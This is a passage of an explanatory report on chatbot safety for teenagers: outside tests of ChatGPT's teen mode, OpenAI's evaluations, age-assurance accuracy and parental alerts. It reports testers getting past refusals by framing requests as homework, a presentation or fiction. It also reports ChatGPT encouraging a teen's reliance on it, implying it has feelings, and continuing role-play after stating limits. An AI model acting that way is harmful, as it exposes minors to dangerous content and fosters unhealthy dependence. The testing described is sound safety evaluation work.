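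An adults-only rule is simpler to write than a teen mode, and the company doesn't have to decide how a chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old. But a 14-year-old who gets past the rule will use a product with no settings for her age.

### How adults pose as teenagers

In a typical test, an adult opens an account with a child's birth date, leaves the default settings on and writes as a teenager might. Some testers send a fixed list of messages, which they can repeat on another product or after an update. Others play a character with a backstory and let the conversation develop, which is closer to real use but harder to repeat. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes using both kinds of conversation and often sending the same message several times, because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. Reviewers then score the replies.

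The institute's ratings combine how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. A product can therefore get the worst rating, "Unacceptable", for a severe but infrequent harm, even if most of its replies are harmless.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT a year before the teen mode. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers invented three teenagers concerned with self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT often recommended crisis lines, but the testers could get around its refusals by claiming they needed the information for a presentation, according to Education Week (2025). The researchers also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and judged just over half of 1,200 replies harmful. The prompts were chosen to be risky and the model was tested without the protections of a teen account, so that figure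 is a poor guide to what teenagers get from ChatGPT today.

ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' group, tested Character.AI in 2025 with accounts registered to children. Its researchers counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, about one every four and a half minutes. This was a serious failure, since the company knew the accounts were registered to minors. The rate depends on which characters the testers chose and what they counted as harmful. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

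*AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), by Common Sense Media with Stanford's Brainstorm mental health lab, compared four major chatbots and rated them "Unacceptable". The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but could not safely deal with the full range of mental health problems. A teenager with an eating disorder or early psychosis may never use the words that the safeguards are best at detecting.

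### ChatGPT before and after the teen mode

The largest outside test of 2026 covers ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute began testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July, before the launch, so it could repeat the same prompts afterwards. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between 25 August and 28 September, and rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for everyone under 18.

For the mental health tests, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 messages should receive a crisis resource in reply. Testers then sent those messages from accounts registered with an age of 13.

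| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

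The institute's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. That figure refers to the 26 percent of replies that included none of the resources in the third row, up from 23 percent before the launch. The increase is about six messages out of 201, which could easily be chance. Most of the replies counted as missed referrals still gave some useful advice. Only 6 percent of all replies failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least three quarters of the replies that named no resource must have suggested one.

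The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent for messages about depression and from 88 to 77 percent for messages about suicide and self-harm, though it rose from 4 to 58 percent for messages about drugs. The missing follow-up questions also matter, because a clinician who hears that a child has hurt herself will ask whether she is safe now.

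But the teen mode may not have caused these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August, during the institute's first round of tests, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. Replies after the launch were also about half as long, which leaves less room for a hotline number or a question. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the teen settings from those of the model changes. It also didn't measure how often its scorers agreed. The results are more reliable as a description of how ChatGPT behaved in September than as a measure of the teen mode's effect.

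Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's objections. The company argues that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s in the same period. An increase in the number of hotlines shown could mean that ChatGPT got better at offering them, or that more teenagers used it or talked about a crisis. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared. (The company also disputes the tests of parental alerts, which need linked accounts, and of its age estimates.)

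#### Friendship and role-play

The institute also sent 168 messages about growing up, friendship and similar subjects from accounts with listed ages of 13 and 17. The replies were mostly the same as before the launch, despite the stricter rules. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged their concern but replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When another tester asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed and added a note about sleep.

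ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a risky relationship with another person, but rarely when the tester seemed too attached to ChatGPT itself. This is a serious gap for a teenager who chats for hours, because the people around her may not know how much she relies on the chatbot.

Some of these replies may comply with OpenAI's rules, because the rules focus on friendship that the chatbot initiates and the testers raised the subject themselves. Others are harder to defend, since ChatGPT implied that it had preferences and feelings when it said it had a favourite colour and described things it was "especially into" doing with people.

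The limits on sexual content were firmer. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, but it sometimes played along when a tester wrote as if the two were already a couple. A filter that catches requests for romance may miss questions that assume the romance already exists. In some violent role-plays, ChatGPT stated a limit and then continued the scene.

### OpenAI's own scores

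OpenAI began publishing under-18 evaluations in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new models with earlier ones on difficult examples drawn from real use. Each score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. The document also reports a separate test for users of all ages, in which software plays a difficult user over a long conversation and every reply counts toward the score.

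| Test | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18, eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Under-18, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Under-18, emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under-18, self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long conversations, emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Long conversations, self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. But it reports no statistically significant differences on these tests. If that includes the 17-point gain for eating disorders, the category probably has only a few dozen test cases. OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates in everyday use should be much lower.

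These scores look much better than the institute's, but the two organisations measured different things. If a girl asks how to hide an injury and ChatGPT kindly declines without mentioning a helpline or a doctor, its reply could pass a test for unsafe replies but fail a test of whether it offered the help she needed. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. Both sets of results suggest that ChatGPT has become fairly good at withholding dangerous information, and the institute's suggest that it is less reliable at directing a child to someone who can help.

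### Why safeguards can weaken in long chats

OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the company said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Other testers have seen the same problem. Common Sense Media concluded in October 2025 that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations", and a month later it asked AI companies to fix the problem. The same year, the consumer group US PIRG tested toys with built-in chatbots and found that the toys mostly deflected unsuitable questions at first, but their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

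A short test can miss such failures because the model works from the whole conversation, and hundreds of lines of friendly role-play can lead it to continue in the same style. The danger may also lie in a pattern across messages. The OpenAI system card describes conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole exchange does. OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports that GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on these cases. A tester with a new account and a list of unrelated questions wouldn't encounter the problem or find out whether the safeguard works.

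A short test can also miss failures that would show up in a long session. If a tester gets 100 acceptable replies in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (a standard rule sets the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials). The institute's testers sent nearly 400 prompts in three hours. At a 3 percent failure rate, a teenager who did the same would get about 12 bad replies.

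The simulated conversations in OpenAI's August tests are the best recent measurement, and they show why test length matters. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on the under-18 test but significantly worse in the long conversations, where about one in ten replies broke the policy. It still did better than the models of early 2026, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The company is investigating why the two results differ.

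The long-conversation score averages all the replies in a conversation, so it doesn't show whether the later ones were worse. OpenAI could find out by putting the same worrying message near the start of some conversations, after 50 messages in others and after 300 in the rest, then comparing the replies. Outside testers could do this too, though it would take them far longer than sending a list of prompts.

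### Whether break reminders shorten sessions

The institute's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. The testers saw none in three-hour sessions when they spread their messages over several chats.

The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that ChatGPT times each chat separately. This conflicts with the reported rule of 90 minutes' use within three hours, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since. If the institute is right, a long role-play in a single chat would trigger a reminder, but a pupil who opens a new chat for each subject could use ChatGPT all evening without getting one.

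The only published figure on how teenagers respond to reminders comes from OpenAI, which reported that nearly half of conversations with a reminder paused or ended soon afterward. The figure lacks a comparison group.

In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they needed a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, the limit reduced teenagers' average use in the company's tests by less than 2 percent, from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok objected that the documents were outdated and taken out of context. Even so, the result is discouraging, because a passcode is more of an obstacle than a notice that a teenager can dismiss.

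Reminders could work better in a chatbot than on TikTok, because a chat has natural pauses while TikTok starts another video. A pupil who has finished her homework may only need a prompt to stop. But the chatbot's replies can encourage her to continue. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT often ended replies with an offer to do more, even in conversations about a crisis. Removing those offers after 90 minutes might be more effective than a reminder.

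Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that companies should set a default time limit that parents can change, instead of leaving parents to set one. A fixed limit would almost certainly reduce time on ChatGPT more than a reminder does, but it could also cut off a distressed teenager who had just begun to explain what was wrong.

### Whether teenagers should have access

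The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute's team, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the greater danger is false confidence among parents who trust the advertised features. The institute is also an advocate, and it discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. However, it publishes many of its prompts and the replies, so readers can judge those directly.

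Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that OpenAI had published no error rates for its age estimates. Golin objected that nobody outside the company can hold it to its promises, and said its earlier restrictions on talk of suicide, violence and drugs either didn't work or "erode over time".

In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI bases its case for access mainly on learning. It compares keeping teenagers away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is a good reason to preserve homework help, but it doesn't show how many of the same teenagers also use ChatGPT for company.

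Homework help and companionship could have different rules. OpenAI could keep algebra help available at any hour but, after a long personal conversation, have ChatGPT stop encouraging the user to continue and recommend talking to a person. The institute's results suggest that ChatGPT can already make that recommendation, since it does so when the worrying relationship is with someone other than ChatGPT.

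A complete ban would be hard to enforce. The institute's testers spent a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds and repeatedly mentioned being 13, but the system never moved them to the teen mode. According to Fried, OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks and applies some extra protections in the meantime. Unless those checks improve, a ban would mostly remove teenagers who gave their real age, and some of them would sign up again as adults.

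## Age assurance: telling children from adults

A teen mode helps only the children whom the company recognises as children. Age assurance is the general name for methods of establishing a user's age or age band. A service using these methods can still treat a child as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a child (a misclassified adult). Engineers often use the term "false positive", which can refer to either error depending on what the software is designed to detect. In tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute, it means a young person whom the software wrongly classifies as old enough. A company searching for minors might use it for an adult it has flagged by mistake.

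### Five methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date the user types | A claimed age | The chatbot company | Nobody checks the claim |
| Age prediction | Account history and behaviour | A guess at whether the user is under 18 | The chatbot company | New accounts have little history, and some adults behave like teenagers |
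| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | An estimated age, or a yes or no | Usually an outside vendor, unless the software runs on the user's phone | Estimates are often years out |
| Identity document | A passport or licence, often with a matching selfie | A verified birth date | Usually an outside vendor | Some people have no document, and others may borrow one |
| Device or app-store signal | An age entered when someone sets up the device | An age band | The maker of the operating system or store | The age may be wrong, or someone else may be using the device |

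Self-declaration still has some value because many teenagers give their real age, but it requires an account. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use Gemini without a Google account, in which case Google has no stated age to act on.

Identity documents are the most reliable way to establish age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* classes them as "high-assurance" because they supply a verified date of birth. They work better for proving that someone is an adult than for telling a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, because many children that age have no document to show, so companies tend to use them as a last resort, when a cheaper method has left a user's age in doubt.

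### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. The system can classify a user as a minor even if they gave an adult birth date, and can change its prediction later. When the system isn't confident or lacks information, ChatGPT is supposed to default to the safer version.

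These signals probably identify some children more easily than others. A pupil who asks about eighth-grade algebra every weekday afternoon gives many clues to their age, though the teacher who sets the homework may ask similar questions. A teenager who uses ChatGPT only for company may look more like a lonely adult.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can usually correct the error through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age estimate. During the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in teen mode and felt that the process for leaving it invaded their privacy.

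When a system mistakes a minor for an adult, the error is harder to correct. The minor may prefer the adult version and so have little reason to report the mistake. A parent who notices the mistake can't fix it alone, because OpenAI allows only the account holder to verify the account's age.

According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. This is the only available error rate, as OpenAI itself has given none. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, it would mean some 12 million missed minors. Sherwood News also gives the 12 percent figure but relies on the same report. The figure dates from early 2026, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. It also leaves out how often the system mistakes adults for minors, which matters because a company can always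 miss fewer minors by flagging more adults.

Speed also matters, especially for long sessions. OpenAI says the system may need up to two weeks to recognise a teenager. If it takes that long, a teenager who chats for three hours a night could spend about 40 hours with only partial protections.

Independent testers could recruit families through schools, confirm each child's age, and record how many hours the child chats before the system moves the account to teen mode. Inviting ChatGPT users to verify their ages would be cheaper, but teenagers who had lied about their age would be the least likely to accept.

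### What moving the threshold does

Suppose that a chatbot has a million accounts and that 10 percent belong to minors. Its age-prediction system catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

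The system misses 10,000 minors. It wrongly flags only one adult in 20, but a third of the accounts it flags belong to adults because adults outnumber minors nine to one. On a homework service where 60 percent of the accounts belonged to minors, only about 4 percent of the accounts flagged by the same system would belong to adults.

Such a system typically scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score at which an account is flagged. Lowering that threshold flags more minors but also more adults. The next table shows the effect on the original million accounts if the scores of minors and adults follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

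| Minors caught | Missed minors | Misclassified adults | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 17,000 | 17% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 247,000 | 71% |

As the share of minors caught rises, more adults are flagged for each additional child. Raising that share from 90 to 95 percent catches 5,000 more minors and flags 45,000 more adults, or nine adults for each additional child. Raising it from 95 to 99 percent flags about 39 adults for each additional child.

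The right threshold for flagging an account as a child's depends on what happens to flagged accounts. A company can accept flagging many adults by mistake if they only lose romantic role-play until they verify their age with a selfie, but not if they lose the service altogether. A mild teen mode therefore allows stricter detection than a ban does.

The correction process adds its own errors because minors can use it too. If a fifth of the 90,000 minors the system caught tried a selfie check, and 5 percent of those who tried passed, 900 would return to the adult version.

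### How well software judges a face

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest independent evaluation of age estimation from faces. It used millions of photographs from visa applications, arrests, immigration offices and border crossings. By August 2025 the updated results covered 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error was 2.0 to 2.6 years for an algorithm from Regula and 4.1 to 6.2 years for one from Viante, depending on the set of photographs.

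With errors of that size, a check that accepts anyone who looks 18 will let many 17-year-olds through. Services can reduce the problem by setting a higher threshold, as some shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The table gives the share of teenagers whom the algorithms judged to be at or above two such thresholds, using the immigration-office photographs. (The medians are calculated from the published results.)

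| True age | Threshold | Best algorithm | Median | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 25 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 28 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 17 | 28 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 26.3% |

A company that chooses a good algorithm and a high threshold can therefore stop nearly all 14-year-olds and most 17-year-olds, but it will also stop many young adults. The algorithm that let the fewest 17-year-olds through at the age-25 threshold also classified about 90 percent of 20-year-olds as under 25, and those adults would have to prove their age in another way.

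Most algorithms also badly overestimated girls' ages more often than boys'. Yoti's newest entry judged 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over, compared with 0.8 percent of boys. One of Innovatrics' algorithms made this mistake with 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 2 percent of those born in Eastern Europe. If a chatbot used such an algorithm, some groups of girls would be far more likely than others to go without teen protections. The gaps are narrowing among newer algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers the May 2026 results.

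The evaluation used photographs taken by officials and didn't include disguises or cosmetics, so a teenager who wants to pass as an adult may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

#### Australia's trial

The Australian government funded a trial that tested age thresholds closer to those that matter for children. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran it. The government reports that the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including tools that check documents and tools that infer age from existing records. The company's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives the results for estimating age from faces, mostly from tests in schools.

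| True age | Judged 13 or over | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | (25% of all under-13s) |
| 11 | 47% | |
| 12 | 63% | |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The software performed poorly on the youngest children. A chatbot that admitted everyone the software judged to be 13 or older would have let in almost half of the 10-year-olds and turned away about a quarter of the 13-year-olds. The trial's commentary is much more favourable than its data. It describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" at the 13 threshold, although 47 percent of the 11-year-olds and 63 percent of the 12-year-olds passed.

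The results for age 16 look better than they should because they leave out two providers that did consistently badly. According to the commentary, the software wrongly rejected 8.5 percent of 16-year-olds and 2.6 percent of 17-year-olds, but the results table gives 13.9 and 8.7 percent.

The software passed 73 percent of the 15-year-olds as 16. Fewer than half would have passed if it were as likely to guess too low as too high, so it must tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. A company could correct for this by raising the threshold, and the trial suggests requiring an estimated age of at least 19 where the real limit is 16.

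The trial recommends a buffer zone for borderline cases. In its example, a service for adults accepts people who appear to be 21 or over, refuses those who appear to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for further proof. This works better for separating adults from children than for separating younger children from older ones, because children near the cutoff age often have no documents. Rules that treat a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old would probably have to rely on what parents or children say.

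### Age signals from a phone or app store

A parent could instead enter a child's age once, when setting up a phone, and let the phone pass an age band to every app. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), as signed in October 2025, takes this approach. From January 2027, it requires operating systems to prompt for the user's age at setup. App developers must request the age signal, which places the user in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law doesn't require anyone to check the age the parent enters. Apple introduced a similar feature in 2025 that lets apps request an age range instead of a birth date.

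Singapore has gone further. According to Koh, app stores there have had to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps, such as dating apps, since April 2026. The stores can establish a user's age from an identity document, credit card details, a face scan or patterns of use.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers a voluntary approach. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes a "child flag" that parents can switch on and that services with age-restricted content must check, without requiring adults to prove their age.

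Herbert and colleagues found that many children use companion chatbots without their parents' knowledge. A device signal has an advantage here because a parent who has entered the child's age doesn't need to know which apps the child later downloads. But the signal does nothing for a child whose parent never entered an age, and an app-based signal may not reach a chatbot that the child opens in a web browser.

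Device signals and age prediction could each catch some minors the other misses. Suppose parents have set a correct age for 60 percent of the minors in the earlier example, and prediction still catches 90 percent of the rest. The two methods together would miss 4,000 of the 100,000 minors, compared with 10,000 for prediction alone, and adding the signal would misclassify hardly any more adults. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because a child using a parent's tablet and account could escape both.

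### The person at the keyboard

These methods all attach an age to an account or a device, but someone else may be using it. If a mother verified her age with ChatGPT on the family tablet and later handed the tablet to her 11-year-old son for homework, ChatGPT would treat him as an adult. It would probably continue to, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the owner has verified their age. This is good for the mother's privacy, but it removes the check most likely to detect that a child is using her account.

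Separate profiles on shared devices would help if families used them. A company could also keep a limited check on verified accounts and ask "Is a child using this?" when the conversation changes sharply. The question would sometimes irritate adults helping with homework, but they could answer it without providing a document.

### Whether to make checks mandatory

Koh argues that age checks should be mandatory because safeguards can't reach all children as long as accounts are optional and nobody verifies the ages users enter. If only some companies check, Koh expects young people to move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. A law covering every service would at least keep companies that check ages from losing teenage users to those that don't.

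ITIF opposes requiring age checks for all users. Some adults have no government identification, and others don't want their names attached to what they ask a chatbot. Someone with an embarrassing medical question might not ask it. ITIF also doubts that bans work, since children often get around them, sometimes with a parent's or friend's account.

The privacy objection is strongest for age checks that require identity documents. OpenAI conceded that asking for identification was "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Deleting the data quickly reduces the risk, but only if the vendor does it. Most face-estimation providers in the Australian trial kept no images. But Biometric Update quotes the trial's warning that some age-check providers were building tools to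 let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, which could lead the providers to collect and keep too much data.

Age prediction involves analysing the habits of every unverified user, including adults. It can seem harmless compared with other methods because most people don't have to provide anything, but they may not realise that when they use the chatbot or what they discuss affects how it responds to them.

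ITIF argues for age estimation over document checks by citing a 99.3 percent success rate for Yoti with 13- to 17-year-olds, but it doesn't give the age threshold, and the figure means little without one. In NIST's tests, Yoti's newest algorithm did about that well with boys at a threshold of 25, but clearly worse with girls.

Mandatory age checks would probably push more children to other services for companionship than for homework. A pupil who wants help with an essay has little reason to leave an assistant that puts her in teen mode, but a teenager who wants a simulated boyfriend has a good reason to leave and may find a small foreign app that ignores the law. The checks could therefore work well for most children but fail for some of those most attached to their chatbots. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with chatbots.

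Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher whom Koh interviewed, suggests making youth safety filters the default for everyone. If companies let adults opt out by proving their age, only those who wanted features such as explicit role-play would need a check. Failing to identify a minor would then do much less harm, and an adult without documents could still use the chatbot for most purposes. For assistants, this seems better than checking everyone. It would make less difference on a companion app whose main attraction is romance, because most of its adult users would want to opt out and the company would still have to check nearly all of them.

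## Parental controls and what parents can see

Parental controls let a parent limit when a child uses a chatbot, change what the chatbot can do, or receive a warning. They work on the phone or tablet, in the chatbot account, or through separate software that records what the child types.

### Controls on the device

Phones and tablets let a parent set time limits and approve each new app. Redeker (2026) describes how this worked in one American family in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*. Her daughter, then about seven, was playing a marble game when an advertisement offered her an AI friend. When the girl tapped download, the tablet sent a request to her mother's phone. The girl explained that she could tell the friend about her day when her mother wasn't around, but her mother said no.

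App approval worked here, but the advertisement had appeared in a game Redeker had approved, which worried her so much that she put both children's tablets in a closet. Her other rules had already been hard to enforce. The children needed her permission to go past a time limit of about 30 minutes, and she had banned screens in bedrooms, but she still found tablets there and the family argued about them. She now runs an online platform for parents, so she has an interest in the subject.

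App approval can separate companionship from homework only when they come in different apps. A parent can refuse PolyBuzz and allow ChatGPT, but the child can still confide in ChatGPT. A time limit on ChatGPT cuts off homework help as well as other conversations, and it may not apply to chatbots in a browser or inside another app.

### Controls on the chatbot account

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and either can end the link at any time. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. If the parents live apart, only one of them can get alerts.

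Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set Quiet Hours and switch off voice, image generation or saved memories. The screen pictured in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* also has switches for sensitive content and for using chats in training. According to The Decoder, teenagers can't change these settings, and the parent gets a notice if the link is removed.

Google and Meta build their controls into family tools that cover more than a chatbot. The table describes theirs as of early 2026.

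| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini for under-13s) | Meta (Instagram supervision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the link | Parent or teenager | Parent | Parent or teenager |
| Can the child end it? | Yes, and the parent is told | Not before 13 | Yes, and the parent is told |
| Time limits | Quiet Hours | Daily limits and bedtimes for the device | Daily limits and blocked hours for the app |
| What parents see of chats | Nothing | No summary announced | Topics but not transcripts, under a plan announced in October 2025 |
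| Alerts | Possible self-harm, eating disorders, and a ban for violent activity | A notice when the child first uses Gemini | Planned for AI chats |

A teenager can unlink her account from her parent's on both OpenAI's and Meta's services, so those controls depend on her cooperation. Common Sense Media says that parents must know ChatGPT's controls exist, take the time to link accounts and get the teenager's permission, and that a determined teenager can still get around them.

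Quiet Hours work well against chatting at two in the morning but do less to limit long sessions, because a child can still chat from the end of school until Quiet Hours begin. Changes to settings may also take time to apply. TechRepublic reports that some affect only new conversations, so a teenager who stays in one long role-play might keep the old settings for a while.

The homework controls are easier to get around. Parents can turn on Study Mode or set Study Hours, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager can leave Study Mode during those hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. A "Show me the answer" option also lets the teenager skip the tutoring. This flexibility is reasonable for a pupil stuck at bedtime, but parents who set Study Hours may think the controls are stricter than they are.

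There appears to be no public figure for how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts, but Snapchat's experience suggests the share could be small. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of its roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents may worry more about chatbots than about Snapchat, and OpenAI has advertised its controls heavily, but a feature that families have to find and set up probably won't reach most children.

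### Monitoring software

Parents who want to see what a child writes can install separate monitoring software, such as the Aura keyboard that supplied the data for the keystroke studies. Because this software works outside the chatbot, it can cover companion apps that have no parental controls.

But parents face the same gaps that limited those studies. A parent who can't see the chatbot's replies might read that a boy typed "ok I'll try that" and not learn what the chatbot had suggested.

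Monitoring software that records typing in every app is much more intrusive than an account link. It also captures a child's messages to friends, so parents who only wanted to know about Character.AI may read about a friend's troubles.

### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to alert the parent, according to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The alert does not include the conversation. In *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to send only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In some cases, OpenAI may contact the emergency services instead.

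Parents receive these alerts by default once the accounts are linked, according to notes on an OpenAI briefing published by the European online safety programme Better Internet for Kids (2026). OpenAI later added an alert for when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It intends this alert to be narrow and to exclude fiction, gaming and general anger. In August 2026, OpenAI announced further alerts about eating disorders.

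Human review mainly serves to reduce false alarms. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a million teenagers have linked accounts, and 1,000 of them write something in a given week that shows serious danger. The software flags 90 percent of those teenagers and 1 percent of the rest. The reviewers would receive about 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. If every flag went straight to a parent, about 11 in 12 warnings would be false.

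At five minutes a case, reviewing them would take about 900 hours a week, or the work of some 23 full-time staff. If the reviewers passed on 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones, the result would be:

| Outcome | Teenagers |
|---|---|
| In danger, parent warned | 810 |
| In danger, parent not warned | 190 |
| Not in danger, parent warned | 500 |

A false alarm may lead to a useful talk or to a humiliating search of the child's phone. After two or three, a parent may stop taking the alerts seriously. Missing a real problem is worse, and the alert system can add to the harm if a parent assumes that no alert means nothing is wrong.

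Brinsa points out that the alert system looks for signs of risk in the teenager and doesn't evaluate ChatGPT's answers. So a curious 13-year-old who gets dangerous advice without sounding upset might never trigger an alert.

### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Two organisations tested the parent alerts in autumn 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a total of two alerts.

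OpenAI objected that a link takes several hours to become active, 송 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*. If some testers started sooner than that, their results would be weak evidence of how the alerts normally work.

The other test led to reports that two of four parents had received no warning. It comes from *Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, the campaign group that published *Fake Friend* under its former name, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group set up an account for a 13-year-old in each of four countries and linked each to a parent account in the same country. It waited at least a day before testing, which should have been long enough for the links to become active.

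From 13 to 16 October, the researchers used each account to ask the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for each one. Ten questions were about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders and ten about substance abuse. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each question that had produced a safe answer, often presenting it as homework or fiction. They kept checking the American and Canadian parents' inboxes and in-app notifications for at least five days after the tests ended.

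| Country | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |
| United States | 0 |
| Canada | 0 |

All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The British parent's alert and the first Irish one arrived within 15 minutes of the first questions on that subject. The second Irish alert came in the follow-up round and warned that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account.

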